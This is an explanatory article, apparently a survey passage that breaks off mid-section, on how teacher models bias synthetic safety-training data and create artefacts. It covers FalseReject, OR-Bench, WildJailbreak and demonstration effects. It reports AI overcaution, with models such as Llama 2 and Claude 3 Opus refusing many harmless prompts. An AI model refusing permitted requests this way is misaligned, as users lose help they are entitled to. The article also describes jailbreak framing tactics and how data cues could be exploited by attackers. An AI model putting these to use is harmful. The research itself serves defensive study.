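# Teacher-model bias and artefacts in synthetic data for AI safety training

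## Synthetic safety data and the model that writes it

Synthetic training data is text that a language model writes and developers use to train a model. In AI safety work, the writer is usually a strong general-purpose model, called the teacher, and the model trained on its text is the student. The student is either a chat model or a safety classifier, also called a guard model. A chat model talks to users and has to decide which requests to answer. A safety classifier labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe so that an operator can block the unsafe ones.

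A teacher model can write prompts that simulate user requests, write answers, or supply labels, such as a verdict that a prompt is harmful or a preference for one answer over another. Bias in the prompts changes which situations the student sees in training, bias in the answers changes how it replies, and bias in the labels changes what it allows and forbids.

Every teacher model's output has regular patterns of phrasing, length and topic, and most teacher models refuse some writing tasks. These patterns end up in the synthetic data. A student model trained on that data may learn to tell safe from unsafe examples by one of these patterns instead of by what makes them safe or unsafe.

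### How models came to write training data

Two papers from December 2022 set the pattern for later work. One of them, *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), started from 175 tasks written by people and had GPT-3 write more. Each request showed GPT-3 eight example instructions, six written by people and two from its own earlier output, and a filter removed new instructions that overlapped too much with old ones. This produced 52,445 instructions, which the team used to train GPT-3 itself. One author checked 200 samples and judged only 58% of the outputs correct and acceptable. In classification tasks, GPT-3 tended to write inputs that fit one label. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, it mostly wrote grammatical sentences. To counter this, the team picked the label first and had the model write an input to match.

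Developers of safety datasets often ask a teacher model for a harmful or harmless prompt and label the result according to the request. But the teacher may not produce what they asked for, so the label can be wrong. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a dataset that presents each task in benign, dual-use and malicious versions, needed a separate checking step because its generator frequently made the dual-use version too malicious or too benign.

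*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used models to produce prompts, answers and labels. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, and a pretrained model, shown a few examples, wrote another 140,335. A model trained only to be helpful answered the prompts, then criticised and revised its answers using a short list of written principles. A feedback model then picked the less harmful of two answers to each prompt, which gave 182,831 comparisons, while people still judged helpfulness.

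Students trained too long on these preferences also picked up an artefact, adding boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. Human data can introduce flaws too. In earlier work by Bai and colleagues, crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss anything controversial.

In both papers, the model that wrote the data and the model trained on it were the same or closely related. Alpaca soon moved to a separate, stronger teacher. According to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), it kept the Self-Instruct method but took its outputs from OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003. Developers now use model-written text throughout training. Anthropic (2026) lists synthetic data generated by other models among the training material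 for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, though it gives no proportions. The text can also take forms other than conversation. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes training on model-written documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably.

### What the student learns from

Supervised fine-tuning shows the student a prompt with one answer and adjusts the student to make that answer more probable. The student imitates the whole answer, including its tone and layout. Preference training uses two answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and makes the chosen one more probable relative to the other, either directly or through a reward model that scores answers. The student can learn from any consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers, including authorship if one model wrote all the chosen answers and another wrote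 all the rejected ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, therefore treat the source of the answers and the method of ranking them as separate choices. A student can also write both answers itself, which makes them self-generated data, and leave only the ranking to a reward model.

Much of safety training concerns refusing requests, and refusals tend to look alike. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) sampled 256 examples from a published safety-tuning dataset and found that most of the refusals among them open with a stock phrase and then give a reason.

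Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, where "kill" means closing a computer program. A request can also be harmful when every word in it is ordinary. If someone asks for help working out from a woman's public photographs which gym she uses and at what hour she leaves it, a good answer could help a stalker. Sometimes the wording doesn't show whether a request is harmful, because the harm lies in the asker's purpose. For example, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) pairs queries such as how to make a fire without matches with one benign scenario and one malicious one.

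In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested early chat models on 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, with 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. They attributed this to lexical overfitting, meaning that the model reacted to particular words rather than to what the user wanted. Refusal rates are far lower today. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports 0.59% through the programming interface and 1.54% on claude.ai, but these figures come from a different and broader set of prompts, so comparing them with the Llama 2 results does not show how large the improvement is. Sonnet 5 refused slightly more than its predecessor. The increase was concentrated on explosives, where the model was sometimes overcautious about questions on safety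 procedures and regulation.

Borderline examples, the prompts and answers near the boundary between allowed and forbidden, matter so much because easy examples leave that boundary almost undetermined. A student model trained only on bomb recipes and cake recipes can separate them perfectly by vocabulary. That rule fails only when a harmless prompt contains violent words or a harmful one lacks them. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) offers some direct support, reporting that training data built around the boundary mainly reduced false refusals on the harmless side of held-out pairs.

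Such examples are hard to get in quantity. Most conversations in a company's logs are nowhere near borderline, and writing examples by hand is slow. Röttger and colleagues produced 450 single-sentence prompts, using dictionaries and GPT-4 to find suitable homonyms and figures of speech. A teacher model can draft thousands of them in an afternoon.

The usual measure of harmful compliance is attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that draw a harmful answer. A lower rate is safer, but a student model that refuses everything scores zero, so the rate means little unless the over-refusal rate is reported too. The rate also depends on what the judge, human or automatic, counts as a success. In *More is Less*, GPT-4o rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used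 judging methods and notes that evaluators differ in how they define success.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many published comparisons of these rates are unsound for this reason, and because studies differ in their prompts and in how many tries the attacker gets. The number of tries alone can outweigh the other differences. If one try succeeds 10% of the time and tries are independent, at least one of ten will succeed 65% of the time. Attack success rates are therefore most useful for comparing students within one study that uses the same prompts, judge and number of tries for each.

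### A simple model of the process

Write $x$ for one example. The teacher samples it from a distribution $q(x \mid i, d)$, where $i$ is the instruction and $d$ the demonstrations, the worked examples that a developer puts in the teacher's prompt to show what is wanted. Some samples never reach the dataset. Filters remove duplicates, off-topic text and examples that a checking model thinks mislabelled, and the teacher refuses to write others. Strictly, a refusal comes before there is any $x$ to reject, but the effect is the same, since the example is missing. Let $a(x)$ be the probability that $x$ survives all this. The dataset then follows

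$$q_a(x) = \frac{q(x \mid i, d)\,a(x)}{\sum_{x'} q(x' \mid i, d)\,a(x')}$$

where the sum underneath only makes the probabilities add up to one. What the student meets in use follows some other distribution, $p(x)$. Teacher bias is the gap between $q_a$ and $p$.

Developers already write instructions to narrow this gap. The prompt for harmless boundary questions in *SSP-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark, tells the generator to favour questions of 8 to 15 words and to leave out justifications such as "for my thesis", on the ground that real users are more direct. *Safety for Whom?*, by contrast, samples target lengths because uncontrolled generation produced too many short prompts. The direction of $q$'s error must depend on the teacher and the instruction, and perhaps also on each team's assumptions about $p$, which is seldom measured. Answers are easier to compare, because people and models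 can reply to the same questions. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025), models' responses to a general question-and-answer dataset were about three times as long as the human ones and less varied in wording.

Developers depart from $p$ on purpose to make borderline prompts far more common in training than in the logs, so a gap is not in itself a fault. An artefact is a regularity that comes from how a dataset was made rather than from what it is meant to represent. It does harm when it predicts the label under $q_a$ but not under $p$. Suppose every harmless prompt in a set asks how to prevent something and every harmful one asks how to do it. The student can then score perfectly by checking for the word "prevent", without learning anything about harm. *The Safety Operator* (2026) keeps explicitly protective wording out of its harmless prompts because models too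 easily recognise prompts with such wording as safe.

Acceptance can create such a cue even when $q$ is balanced. Suppose a teacher sets out to write 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, half of each blunt and half with a stated reason. It refuses to write 80% of the blunt harmful requests, and all the others are kept. The dataset then has 500 blunt harmless requests and 100 blunt harmful ones, so 83% of its blunt requests are harmless. If blunt requests are no more likely than others to be harmless in real use, the student has learned a false cue, which an attacker can exploit by making requests bluntly.

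In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) worked out the general case for human annotators. If two labels are equally likely whatever the feature, and the collection process rejects with probability $r$ any example that combines the feature with one particular label, then the other label has probability $1/(2-r)$ among the surviving examples with that feature. With $r = 0.8$, this is the 83% above. The formula does not depend on the number of examples, so collecting more data by the same process does not reduce the bias. A larger dataset only makes smaller biases detectable. At two standard errors, a word that occurs 100 times must go with one label 60% of the time to be distinguishable from chance, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 51%.

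Gardner and colleagues use a stricter standard than the one used here. They count every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, arguing that meaning lies in how words combine. This is too strong as a description of $p$ for safety data, since a request that mentions a bomb is probably somewhat more likely to be harmful than one that mentions a cake. It works better as a warning about student models. A model that relies on "bomb" because the word is informative will still refuse the historian and the game player, which is the failure that XSTest found.

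Student models do pick up such cues. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, a trained model given only a single word assigned the label associated with that word 8 to 15 percentage points more probability, on average, when the word was a strong artefact than when it was a weak one. Testing can miss this if the test prompts come from the same process as the training prompts, because the artefact predicts the label there too and relying on it raises the score. This risk is current because models now also write test material. In the multi-turn tests of Claude Sonnet 5, policy experts specified a simulated user's persona, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the user's messages.

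Researchers have studied parts of this process in several ways. Published pipelines show which instructions, demonstrations and filters developers chose, but not what other choices would have produced. Prompting experiments keep the teacher fixed and vary $i$ or $d$ to measure how $q$ changes. Inspections of finished datasets compare $q_a$ with human text or look for cues to the label, but they don't establish whether a cue affects a student. That requires training otherwise identical students on data from different teachers and testing them on prompts from another source, and the result is established only for the models and dataset sizes tested. Work on hidden trait transfer examines whether a teacher's disposition can reach the student through text with no apparent connection to it, a possibility that an account based on visible features leaves out. Tests of remedies change the teacher,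 the prompt or the filter and measure the student again.

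## How borderline examples are generated in practice

FalseReject (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of about 16,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, covering 44 safety-related topics from insults to medical advice. The paper includes the instructions for every model in its pipeline, so readers can follow an example from start to finish.

### FalseReject

Zhang and colleagues started from eight existing safety datasets and used Llama-3.1-405B to list the people, places, objects and concepts in each prompt. The model produced several candidate lists, and a further model call picked the best. They call the result an entity graph, although the published instruction specifies only a flat list. It is meant to make the generated prompts more varied, since models tend to repeat themselves when they write thousands of prompts from one instruction.

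Three model roles then work in a loop. A Generator takes the harmful original and its entities and writes a prompt that looks unsafe but isn't. A Discriminator judges whether the prompt really is unsafe and explains why, and the Generator uses that explanation to write a more alarming version in the next round. Each version also goes to four target models (Llama-3.1-70B, Llama-3.2-1B, Mistral-7B and Command R+) and is kept only if at least one of them refuses it. An Orchestrator makes the final decision, and the loop ends when it accepts a prompt. Zhang and colleagues recommend a strong model such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet for all three roles, with different instructions for each. After generating the prompts, they removed near-duplicates and balanced the topics.

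One of the resulting prompts asks how to secretly monitor a child's social media to protect them from predators. Another asks which secret ingredients food companies put in chocolate spreads to make children dependent on them.

Three annotators checked each candidate for the 1,100 test prompts. A prompt was kept if it looked sensitive at a one-second glance, at least part of its context was unsafe or sensitive, and a partial answer with clarifications would be better than a refusal. These criteria are looser than requiring the prompt to be harmless. The 15,000 training prompts were selected using the models' judgements, without human review.

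The training answers follow a fixed plan in which the teacher points out that the request has more than one reading, answers the safe reading in full, warns about the unsafe one and closes with a caution. Zhang and colleagues recommend Claude 3.5 Sonnet for writing these answers too. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a second set, with visible reasoning, for student models that reason before they reply.

To measure the data's effect, the team fine-tuned five small base models on 12,000 general examples, with and without 1,300 examples from FalseReject. An answer to a harmless prompt counted as a success if it complied fully or partly, and an answer to a harmful prompt counted if it refused or complied only with a safe part of the request. For Llama-3 8B trained on ordinary instruction data, adding the FalseReject examples raised the success rate from 57% to 99% on FalseReject's own test prompts and from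 45% to 65% on a hard subset of OR-Bench, an older benchmark. Its scores on four sets of harmful prompts were already about 95% or higher and hardly changed. The gain on OR-Bench was about half as large as on FalseReject's own prompts, and OR-Bench was not a fully independent test because it was one of FalseReject's eight sources.

When the general examples were reasoning problems instead, the student refused too rarely. It answered nearly every harmless prompt but scored only 17% on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Adding FalseReject raised that score to 100%.

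That effect is surprising for a dataset whose prompts are all supposed to be harmless. The most likely cause is the answer plan, which shows the student how to help with a safe reading of a prompt and decline the rest. Such an answer counts as a success whether the prompt is harmful or harmless, so a student that applied the plan to every prompt would score 100% on both kinds. The results are good evidence that students learn the plan, but weaker evidence that they learn to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The training also did not make the students easier to attack. The success rate of one automated attack against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 51.5% to 45.5%, though the most effective attack still succeeded 84.5% of the time.

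### OR-Bench and WildJailbreak

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler version of the same idea a year earlier. The researchers needed harmful prompts to start from and expected GPT-4's safety training to interfere with writing them, so they used Mixtral 8x7B, which has fewer restrictions. Mixtral wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, then rewrote each one as five prompts meant to be harmless but still provoke a refusal.

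The model's first rewrites tended to move the harmful act into a film or a game, or to add words such as "safe" and "legal". The team told it to avoid both and gave it five demonstrations, which made the rewrites more varied. Asking for five versions at once also helped, because some came out closer to the harmful original than others.

Some rewrites were still harmful, so GPT-4-turbo, Llama-3-70b and Gemini-1.5-pro voted on each one, and those that a majority judged safe went into the dataset. Mistral-7B then answered some of the rejected prompts, and if the panel judged its answer safe, the prompt was included too. A prompt's label could therefore depend on how one weak model happened to reply. The benchmark has 80,000 prompts meant to be harmless, a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three of the largest or newest models refused, and 600 harmful prompts to detect models that answer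 everything.

Researchers still use OR-Bench to measure over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) includes OR-Bench and its hard subset among its test sets, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 962 manually filtered prompts from it. However, OR-Bench results don't carry over to other tests. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), several models refused substantially more of the safe prompts in XSTest than of those in OR-Bench.

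WildJailbreak, a training set of 262,000 prompts with answers, contains harmful and benign requests. Both kinds are either stated plainly or put in adversarial form, wrapped in the elaborate framing that people use to get around refusals. According to *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), GPT-4 wrote 50,050 plain harmful prompts across 13 risk categories and the same number of plain benign prompts, with the benign ones modelled on the kinds of misleading wording in XSTest. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers.

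For the adversarial half, the team collected framing tactics from logs of real conversations. Mixtral and GPT-4 rewrote each plain harmful prompt using two to seven of these tactics, and filters removed rewrites that had strayed off topic or no longer posed a risk. The benign prompts went through a similar process. The result was 82,728 adversarial harmful prompts and 78,706 adversarial benign ones. Recent work on attacks, such as *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026), still draws on the dataset.

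The design also let the team leave out one group at a time. A Llama 2 7B student trained on all four groups refused 1.6% of the adversarial benign test prompts. A student trained only on the two harmful groups refused 54.4% of them, while its refusals of XSTest's plain safe prompts rose only from 8.8% to 10.0%. A student whose only safety data was plain harmful prompts refused 2.0% of the adversarial benign prompts. The student trained on both harmful groups had apparently learned to treat elaborate framing as a sign of harm, because all the elaborately framed prompts in its safety data were harmful. The test used only 250 adversarial benign prompts, which came from the same pipeline as the training data, but a gap of more than 50 points is too large to be noise.

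### Three versions of one text, and a grid of topics

A teacher can also write safe, borderline and unsafe examples together. In *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification*, Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro (2025) had GPT-3.5 turn each of 15,869 human-written posts about mental health into three short scene descriptions for an image generator in a therapy application. The safe version had to recast the experience in a hopeful way. The borderline version had to express distress without describing any harm, and it could be metaphorical. The risky version had to show something concrete from one of six harm categories, without using metaphor.

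These instructions tie the label to a style of writing. A classifier could sort much of the data by checking whether a text is hopeful, figurative or literal. However, people in distress may describe it literally without being in danger, and a metaphor can be a warning sign. Pinzuti and colleagues acknowledge that stylistic artefacts may have inflated their results for distinguishing safe from unsafe text. GPT-3.5 also chose the harm category for each risky version, picking suicide and self-harm 8,331 times and criminal planning 30 times. Some of that imbalance must come from the posts themselves, but the design gives no way to tell how much.

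Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE-RT*, aimed to cover a wide range of harms. They had a Mistral model split a published list of harms with 32 subcategories into roughly 300 narrower topics. A model with little safety training then wrote blog posts, articles and similar texts on each topic. The team chose this model after two others, both released as uncensored, declined many of the tasks. Mixtral extracted requests from the texts in nine formats, including direct questions and role-play, and repeated the step to vary them. Writing long texts first brings up subtasks missing from the list. The pipeline, called SAGE, produced 51,000 prompts with answers. For preference training, the rejected answer came from the unrestricted model and the chosen one was a refusal from Llama 3, so knowing which model wrote an answer is enough to tell whether it was chosen or rejected.

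SAGE covers harmful requests in great detail but includes no harmless counterparts, so a student has to learn the boundary between the two from other training data. The WildJailbreak result suggests that a student trained only on data like SAGE's would refuse many harmless requests.

### What counts as difficult

Rewriting a harmful seed keeps the new prompt close to a harmful one in topic and vocabulary, but someone then has to check that the harm is gone. Contrasting pairs keep the topic the same on both sides. *Safety for Whom?* does this by turning each harmful training prompt into two neighbouring ones and varying how clearly they call for a refusal. Any other consistent difference between the two sides can still become a cue, as the emotional-safety data shows. Filling a grid of topics, as SAGE does with harms and FakeHarm does with 18 types of harmless but dangerous-looking prompt,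 ensures that every listed topic is covered, but not that topics are as common in the data as they are in use. Keeping the prompts that a target model gets wrong focuses the data on that model's failures, which other models may not share.

*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) uses a pipeline inspired by FalseReject that defines a prompt's difficulty by its meaning. The pipeline's instructions separate a request's intent from the action it asks about. A prompt is difficult if one of these is harmless and the other is harmful or ambiguous, or if both are ambiguous. Under that rule, a request with a harmful purpose and an innocent-looking action could count as one the student should answer. The instructions also require every prompt to be fundamentally harmless, so the Generator has to reconcile this requirement with the definition of difficulty.

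| Data | Route to the boundary | What makes an example difficult or borderline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalseReject, Zhang and colleagues | Rewriting a seed, then keeping what target models refuse | At least one of four models refuses a harmless prompt | The four models and the Orchestrator |
| OR-Bench hard subset, Cui and colleagues | Rewriting a seed, then keeping what target models refuse | At least three leading models refuse a harmless prompt | Those models and a panel of three judges |
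| WildJailbreak, *WildTeaming at Scale* | Contrasting groups | A harmless prompt resembles a harmful one in wording or framing | Mainly the models that write the prompts |
| Emotional-safety data, Pinzuti and colleagues | Contrasting versions of one post | Distress without explicit harm | GPT-3.5 |
| SAGE, Kumar and colleagues | Filling a grid of topics | A narrow subtopic or subtask of a known harm | The models that expand the list and extract requests |
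| *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* | Making easy harmless prompts harder | Intent and action point different ways, or both are ambiguous | The Generator and a Judge model |

An example can be difficult by one of these standards and easy by another. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 8.5% of a sample from OR-Bench, 13.2% of XSTest and 58% of FalseReject's test prompts. Difficulty measured by refusals also goes out of date. Llama-2-70b refused 96% of the prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset, while Llama-3.1-70B refused 3%.

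Selecting by refusal has another side effect, because models refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones. Let $h$ be the share of prompts in a pool that are harmful despite having passed the safety check. Let $r_h$ be the probability that a harmful prompt draws enough refusals to enter the hard subset, and $r_b$ the same probability for a harmless prompt. The harmful share of the hard subset is then

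$$\frac{h\,r_h}{h\,r_h + (1-h)\,r_b}$$

Cui and colleagues put $h$ at about 1.8% for OR-Bench. Suppose, for illustration, that $r_h$ is 30% and $r_b$ is 1%. The hard subset would then hold about 1,200 prompts, close to its real size, and 35% of them would be harmful. The hard subset can therefore contain a much larger share of harmful prompts than the pool it came from, and a student that learns to answer everything in it also learns to answer harmful requests.

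The 1.8% is a rough figure. The accuracy rates behind it are consistent with a trial of 100 prompts in which the panel passed four of the 25 harmful ones. The panel's verdict was also one of the five votes that determined the correct labels. The obvious safeguard is to check the selected prompts by hand, as Zhang and colleagues did for their test set.

### When a model draws the line

When a model decides which prompts are harmful, its judgments set the dataset's boundary between harmful and harmless. Cui and colleagues tried Claude 3 Opus as a judge but left it off the panel because it was too conservative and agreed less with the other models. Claude 3 Opus then refused 91% of the benchmark's hard subset, against 10% for Mistral Large. The team cites its strictness as a judge as further evidence that it over-refuses. But both results could come from the same difference in how Claude and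 the panel classify prompts, and the benchmark used the panel's classification. A stricter panel would have accepted fewer prompts as harmless, and Claude's measured over-refusal would probably have been lower. The benchmark alone therefore can't establish that Claude 3 Opus over-refuses, though the finding may well be right, since Anthropic's report on Claude 3.5 also indicated a high over-refusal rate for Claude 3.

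FalseReject instructs its Discriminator to lean towards "safe" whenever a prompt is ambiguous. Borderline prompts are ambiguous almost by definition, so this instruction probably decides many of the verdicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model Zhang and colleagues recommend for judging, has a 58% refusal rate, which also suggests that the instructions affect the verdicts. A model told to look past appearances may approve a prompt that it would refuse if a user sent it. Changing either the model or its instructions could therefore move the boundary between safe and unsafe prompts in such a dataset.

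*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* compared two judge models and found a correlation of 0.99 between their over-refusal results, but only 0.36 between their results for harmful compliance on borderline outputs. The judges were rating answers, not prompts, but the same kind of judgement decides what enters a dataset.

Pipeline descriptions are also poor evidence that the examples resemble real requests. FalseReject scores 0.26 and OR-Bench 0.35 on one measure of overlap between texts, where lower means more varied, but a varied set can still be unrealistic. WildJailbreak's tactics and the mental-health posts came from real people, though models rewrote both. FalseReject is further removed from real requests because one of its sources is OR-Bench, for which Mixtral wrote both the seeds and the rewrites.

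Instructions to the generating model don't guarantee what its text will contain. Cui and colleagues told Mixtral to avoid explicit safety terms such as "legal" and "safe". Yet one of the prompts they chose to illustrate the finished dataset asks for help accessing restricted data "in a legal and authorized manner", and another asks about "safely and legally" bringing prohibited items to a secure area for a demonstration.

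## Experiments on prompting with no example, one example or several

A developer can describe the desired examples in words, show the teacher model demonstrations, or do both. Zero-shot prompting uses no demonstrations, one-shot prompting uses one, and few-shot prompting uses several. Developers often send the same prompt to the teacher thousands of times, so a single demonstration can affect a whole dataset.

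### What a demonstration fixes

*EVOREFUSE* (2025), a method for generating harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse, includes an instruction with exactly one demonstration. Following this instruction, the teacher makes a request harmful and then invents an imaginary scenario in which it is harmless again. The demonstration starts with a question about killing a Python process, changes it to one about killing a person, and ends with "in battlefield games, how can I kill a person".

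The written instruction would allow a courtroom or a novel as well as a game. But the demonstration also has a nine-word question, a violent topic, a setting named at the start and a particular degree of apparent danger. The prompt doesn't indicate which of these features the developer wants repeated and which are incidental. A teacher that repeats all of them will write a thousand short questions about violence in games. Other developers, including Cui and colleagues, rule out fictional settings altogether.

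Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, summarise earlier research on what models learn from demonstrations. Some of it suggests that the format, the set of possible labels and the kind of input often matter more than whether the labels are correct. Other studies found that correct labels can matter a great deal, depending on the model and the prompt, and that the choice and order of demonstrations have strong effects.

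A simple model shows why one demonstration can narrow the output so much. Suppose the prompt is compatible with several patterns, and write $h$ for one of them. The teacher's output is then a mixture:

$$q(x \mid i, d) = \sum_h P(h \mid i, d)\, q(x \mid h)$$

Suppose also that each demonstration is a random draw from the intended pattern. A broad pattern covers 1,000 kinds of prompt, a narrow one covers ten of those, and both are equally plausible beforehand. A demonstration that fits both has a one in ten chance of appearing under the narrow pattern and a one in 1,000 chance under the broad one, so it is 100 times more likely under the narrow pattern. A second such demonstration raises the ratio to 10,000, but a single demonstration from outside the narrow pattern rules that pattern out. Real models may not weigh evidence this way, but the calculation is a reason to care more about how demonstrations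 differ than about how many there are.

Published few-shot prompts often use very similar demonstrations. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) prompts the teacher for a verb and two questions that use it, one harmless and one harmful. For "kill", the harmless question is about a stuck Linux process and the harmful one is about a neighbour's dog. Sharing the verb stops it from giving the label away. But every question begins with "How to", and in the four demonstrations for "kill", "frame", "resist" and "disable", every harmful question mentions a person and no harmless one does. If the teacher copies that difference, a student could tell harmful questions from harmless ones by words such as "someone".

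### The bomb and the PC

Several teams have instructed a teacher model to turn harmful questions into harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure. A developer might demonstrate this by turning "how to build a bomb" into "how to build a pc". In *SafeSwitch* (2025), GPT-4 first explained what was wrong with a harmful prompt, then replaced each harmful word with another of the same part of speech. It could change the topic but had to keep the structure. The prompt for *STAR-1* (2025), a small safety dataset for reasoning models, includes several example rewrites, one of which turns a question about making a bomb into one about a baking soda volcano.

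Most of a thousand outputs modelled on the bomb and PC pair would probably be questions of about five words beginning with "how to", with no context or reason for asking. Most would also be plainly harmless, because the demonstration replaces a weapon with an everyday object. They would be useful for teaching a student model that "how to build" isn't dangerous in itself, but few would be borderline.

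If the dataset pairs each harmless rewrite with its harmful original and both have the same sentence structure, that structure can't reveal the label. *SafeSwitch* kept the structure so that its small classifier, trained on a model's internal activity, wouldn't rely on writing style. But the replaced words still distinguish the two versions, so a student can score perfectly by vocabulary alone, for example by treating "bomb" as harmful and "cake" as harmless. It would then refuse a question about how to build a bomb shelter.

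The result is different if the harmful prompts come from somewhere else. Suppose the developer adds the thousand rewrites to a thousand harmful prompts from chat logs, of which 100 are short "how to" questions. The dataset then has 1,100 short "how to" questions, and 91% of them are harmless. A student could learn that short "how to" questions are safe, which would make it easier to attack. If the developer used only the harmful originals, the same wording could become a reason to refuse. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* looks for such wording by having a model extract the harmless events from a harmful query and write a version that keeps them. To check that no harm is left in the new version, it requires that GPT-4o answer it.

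*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) used a language model to make minimal changes to harmful prompts while keeping the syntax parallel, with mixed results. A tutorial on making a bomb became a tutorial on making a book, and a request about a bomb "or other explosive device" became one about a cake "or other dessert device", which no real user would write. A script to exploit software vulnerabilities became a script to identify them, which is much closer to the boundary between harmful and harmless requests because attackers and defenders both look for vulnerabilities.

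Zero-shot instructions can also require a rewritten prompt to stay close to the original. *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024) instructs GPT-4 to make a harmful question harmless while changing its content as little as possible. With no demonstration to show what to keep, GPT-4 has to choose. *SafeSwitch* instead lets the content change, and *STAR-1* requires a rewrite that nobody would find suspicious. The instruction to change as little as possible should produce more borderline prompts than the other two, but also more that are still harmful.

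### One example, replaced after every request

In *Making Large Language Models Better Data Creators*, Lee, Pujara and colleagues (2023) tested prompting with a single demonstration. They showed gpt-3.5-turbo one question with its answer options and correct answer, and asked for five more in the same format with different content and answers. The instruction didn't describe the task. They picked the first demonstration at random from a human-written dataset, and the experiment covered ten such datasets of multiple-choice and yes/no questions, on topics from everyday knowledge to biomedicine. For the yes/no questions, they put the answer before the question so that the model would write a question to fit it, much as Self-Instruct had done for classification tasks.

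Lee and colleagues expected that one fixed demonstration might limit variety, so they replaced it with the model's own outputs as generation went on, still using only one demonstration per request. They compared four ways of choosing the replacement: using a random output from the latest batch, the output least similar in meaning to the last demonstration, the most similar output, or every output in turn.

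They then trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on each generated dataset and on the same number of human-written examples. Familiar test questions came from the human-written dataset that supplied the first demonstration, and shifted ones came from a different dataset of the same type. The table shows the published accuracies averaged over ten tests of each kind.

| Training data | Familiar test questions | Shifted test questions |
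|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 68.1% | 52.2% |
| Generated, random replacement | 58.0% | 51.9% |
| Generated, least similar replacement | 57.0% | 52.0% |
| Generated, most similar replacement | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Generated, every output used in turn | 61.9% | 56.9% |

Human-written data was clearly better than generated data on familiar questions. The difference was largest on CommonsenseQA, where human-written data gave 68.2% and the best generated data gave 48.5%. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the two were almost equal, at 87.1% and 85.7%.

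Lee and colleagues conclude that models trained on generated data do consistently better than those trained on human data when tested on questions from a different distribution. The averages support this for only two of the four methods, which kept each demonstration close to earlier ones or used every output in turn. With random replacement, generated data was no better than human data. Some human-data scores were also very low. A student model trained on 160 human-written questions from WinoGrande scored 44.7% on PIQA, where guessing between two options gives 50%. The largest gain, from 67.1% to 81.4%, came from training on one biomedical dataset and testing on another.

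The comparison between the four methods is more relevant to demonstrations because the teacher and the instruction stayed the same. On familiar BioASQ questions, accuracy was 67.1% when the replacement was the least similar output and 85.7% when every output was used in turn. Some of that difference may be due to chance, since the training set had only 670 examples. But the least similar method was also the worst on average, although it did the most to encourage variety.

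Drift probably explains this. On RiddleSense, another of the ten datasets, accuracy fell at some points as the team added later data from the random and least similar methods, but it rose steadily with data from the other two methods. Using every output in turn as a demonstration should reduce drift because it takes fewer generations to produce the same number of examples. With five outputs per request, a chain that passes on one demonstration at a time needs 2,000 rounds to produce 10,000 examples, and each round can move further from the original. A tree that uses every output needs six generations, because the number of new examples grows fivefold each time.

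Drift would be more serious for borderline safety data than for Lee and colleagues' question-answering tasks, which had no boundary comparable to the one between harmless and harmful outputs. If a supposedly harmless output is in fact harmful and becomes the next demonstration, the teacher may copy the mistake. If 5% of the outputs from harmless demonstrations were harmful, and harmful demonstrations produced only harmful outputs, 26% of the outputs would be harmful by the sixth generation of the tree. These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, and a check after each generation would reduce the damage.

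Their experiment doesn't show whether one demonstration is better than none or than several, since every version used one at a time. No version kept the demonstration fixed, so the experiment also can't show how much variety the replacement added. They acknowledge that they didn't study the choice of the first demonstration and that a more careful choice might have worked better. The teacher model dates from June 2023, and current models may drift less.

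### Demonstrations compared with seeds

A developer can give the model the beginning of a real text to continue, instead of complete examples. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, compared the two approaches by generating professional biographies with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. They used a source set of 27,752 human-written biographies, divided evenly between 28 professions. In few-shot generation, the prompt named a profession and included three real biographies from it, newly drawn for each prompt. In seeded generation, the model continued the first 5 to 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of a real biography.

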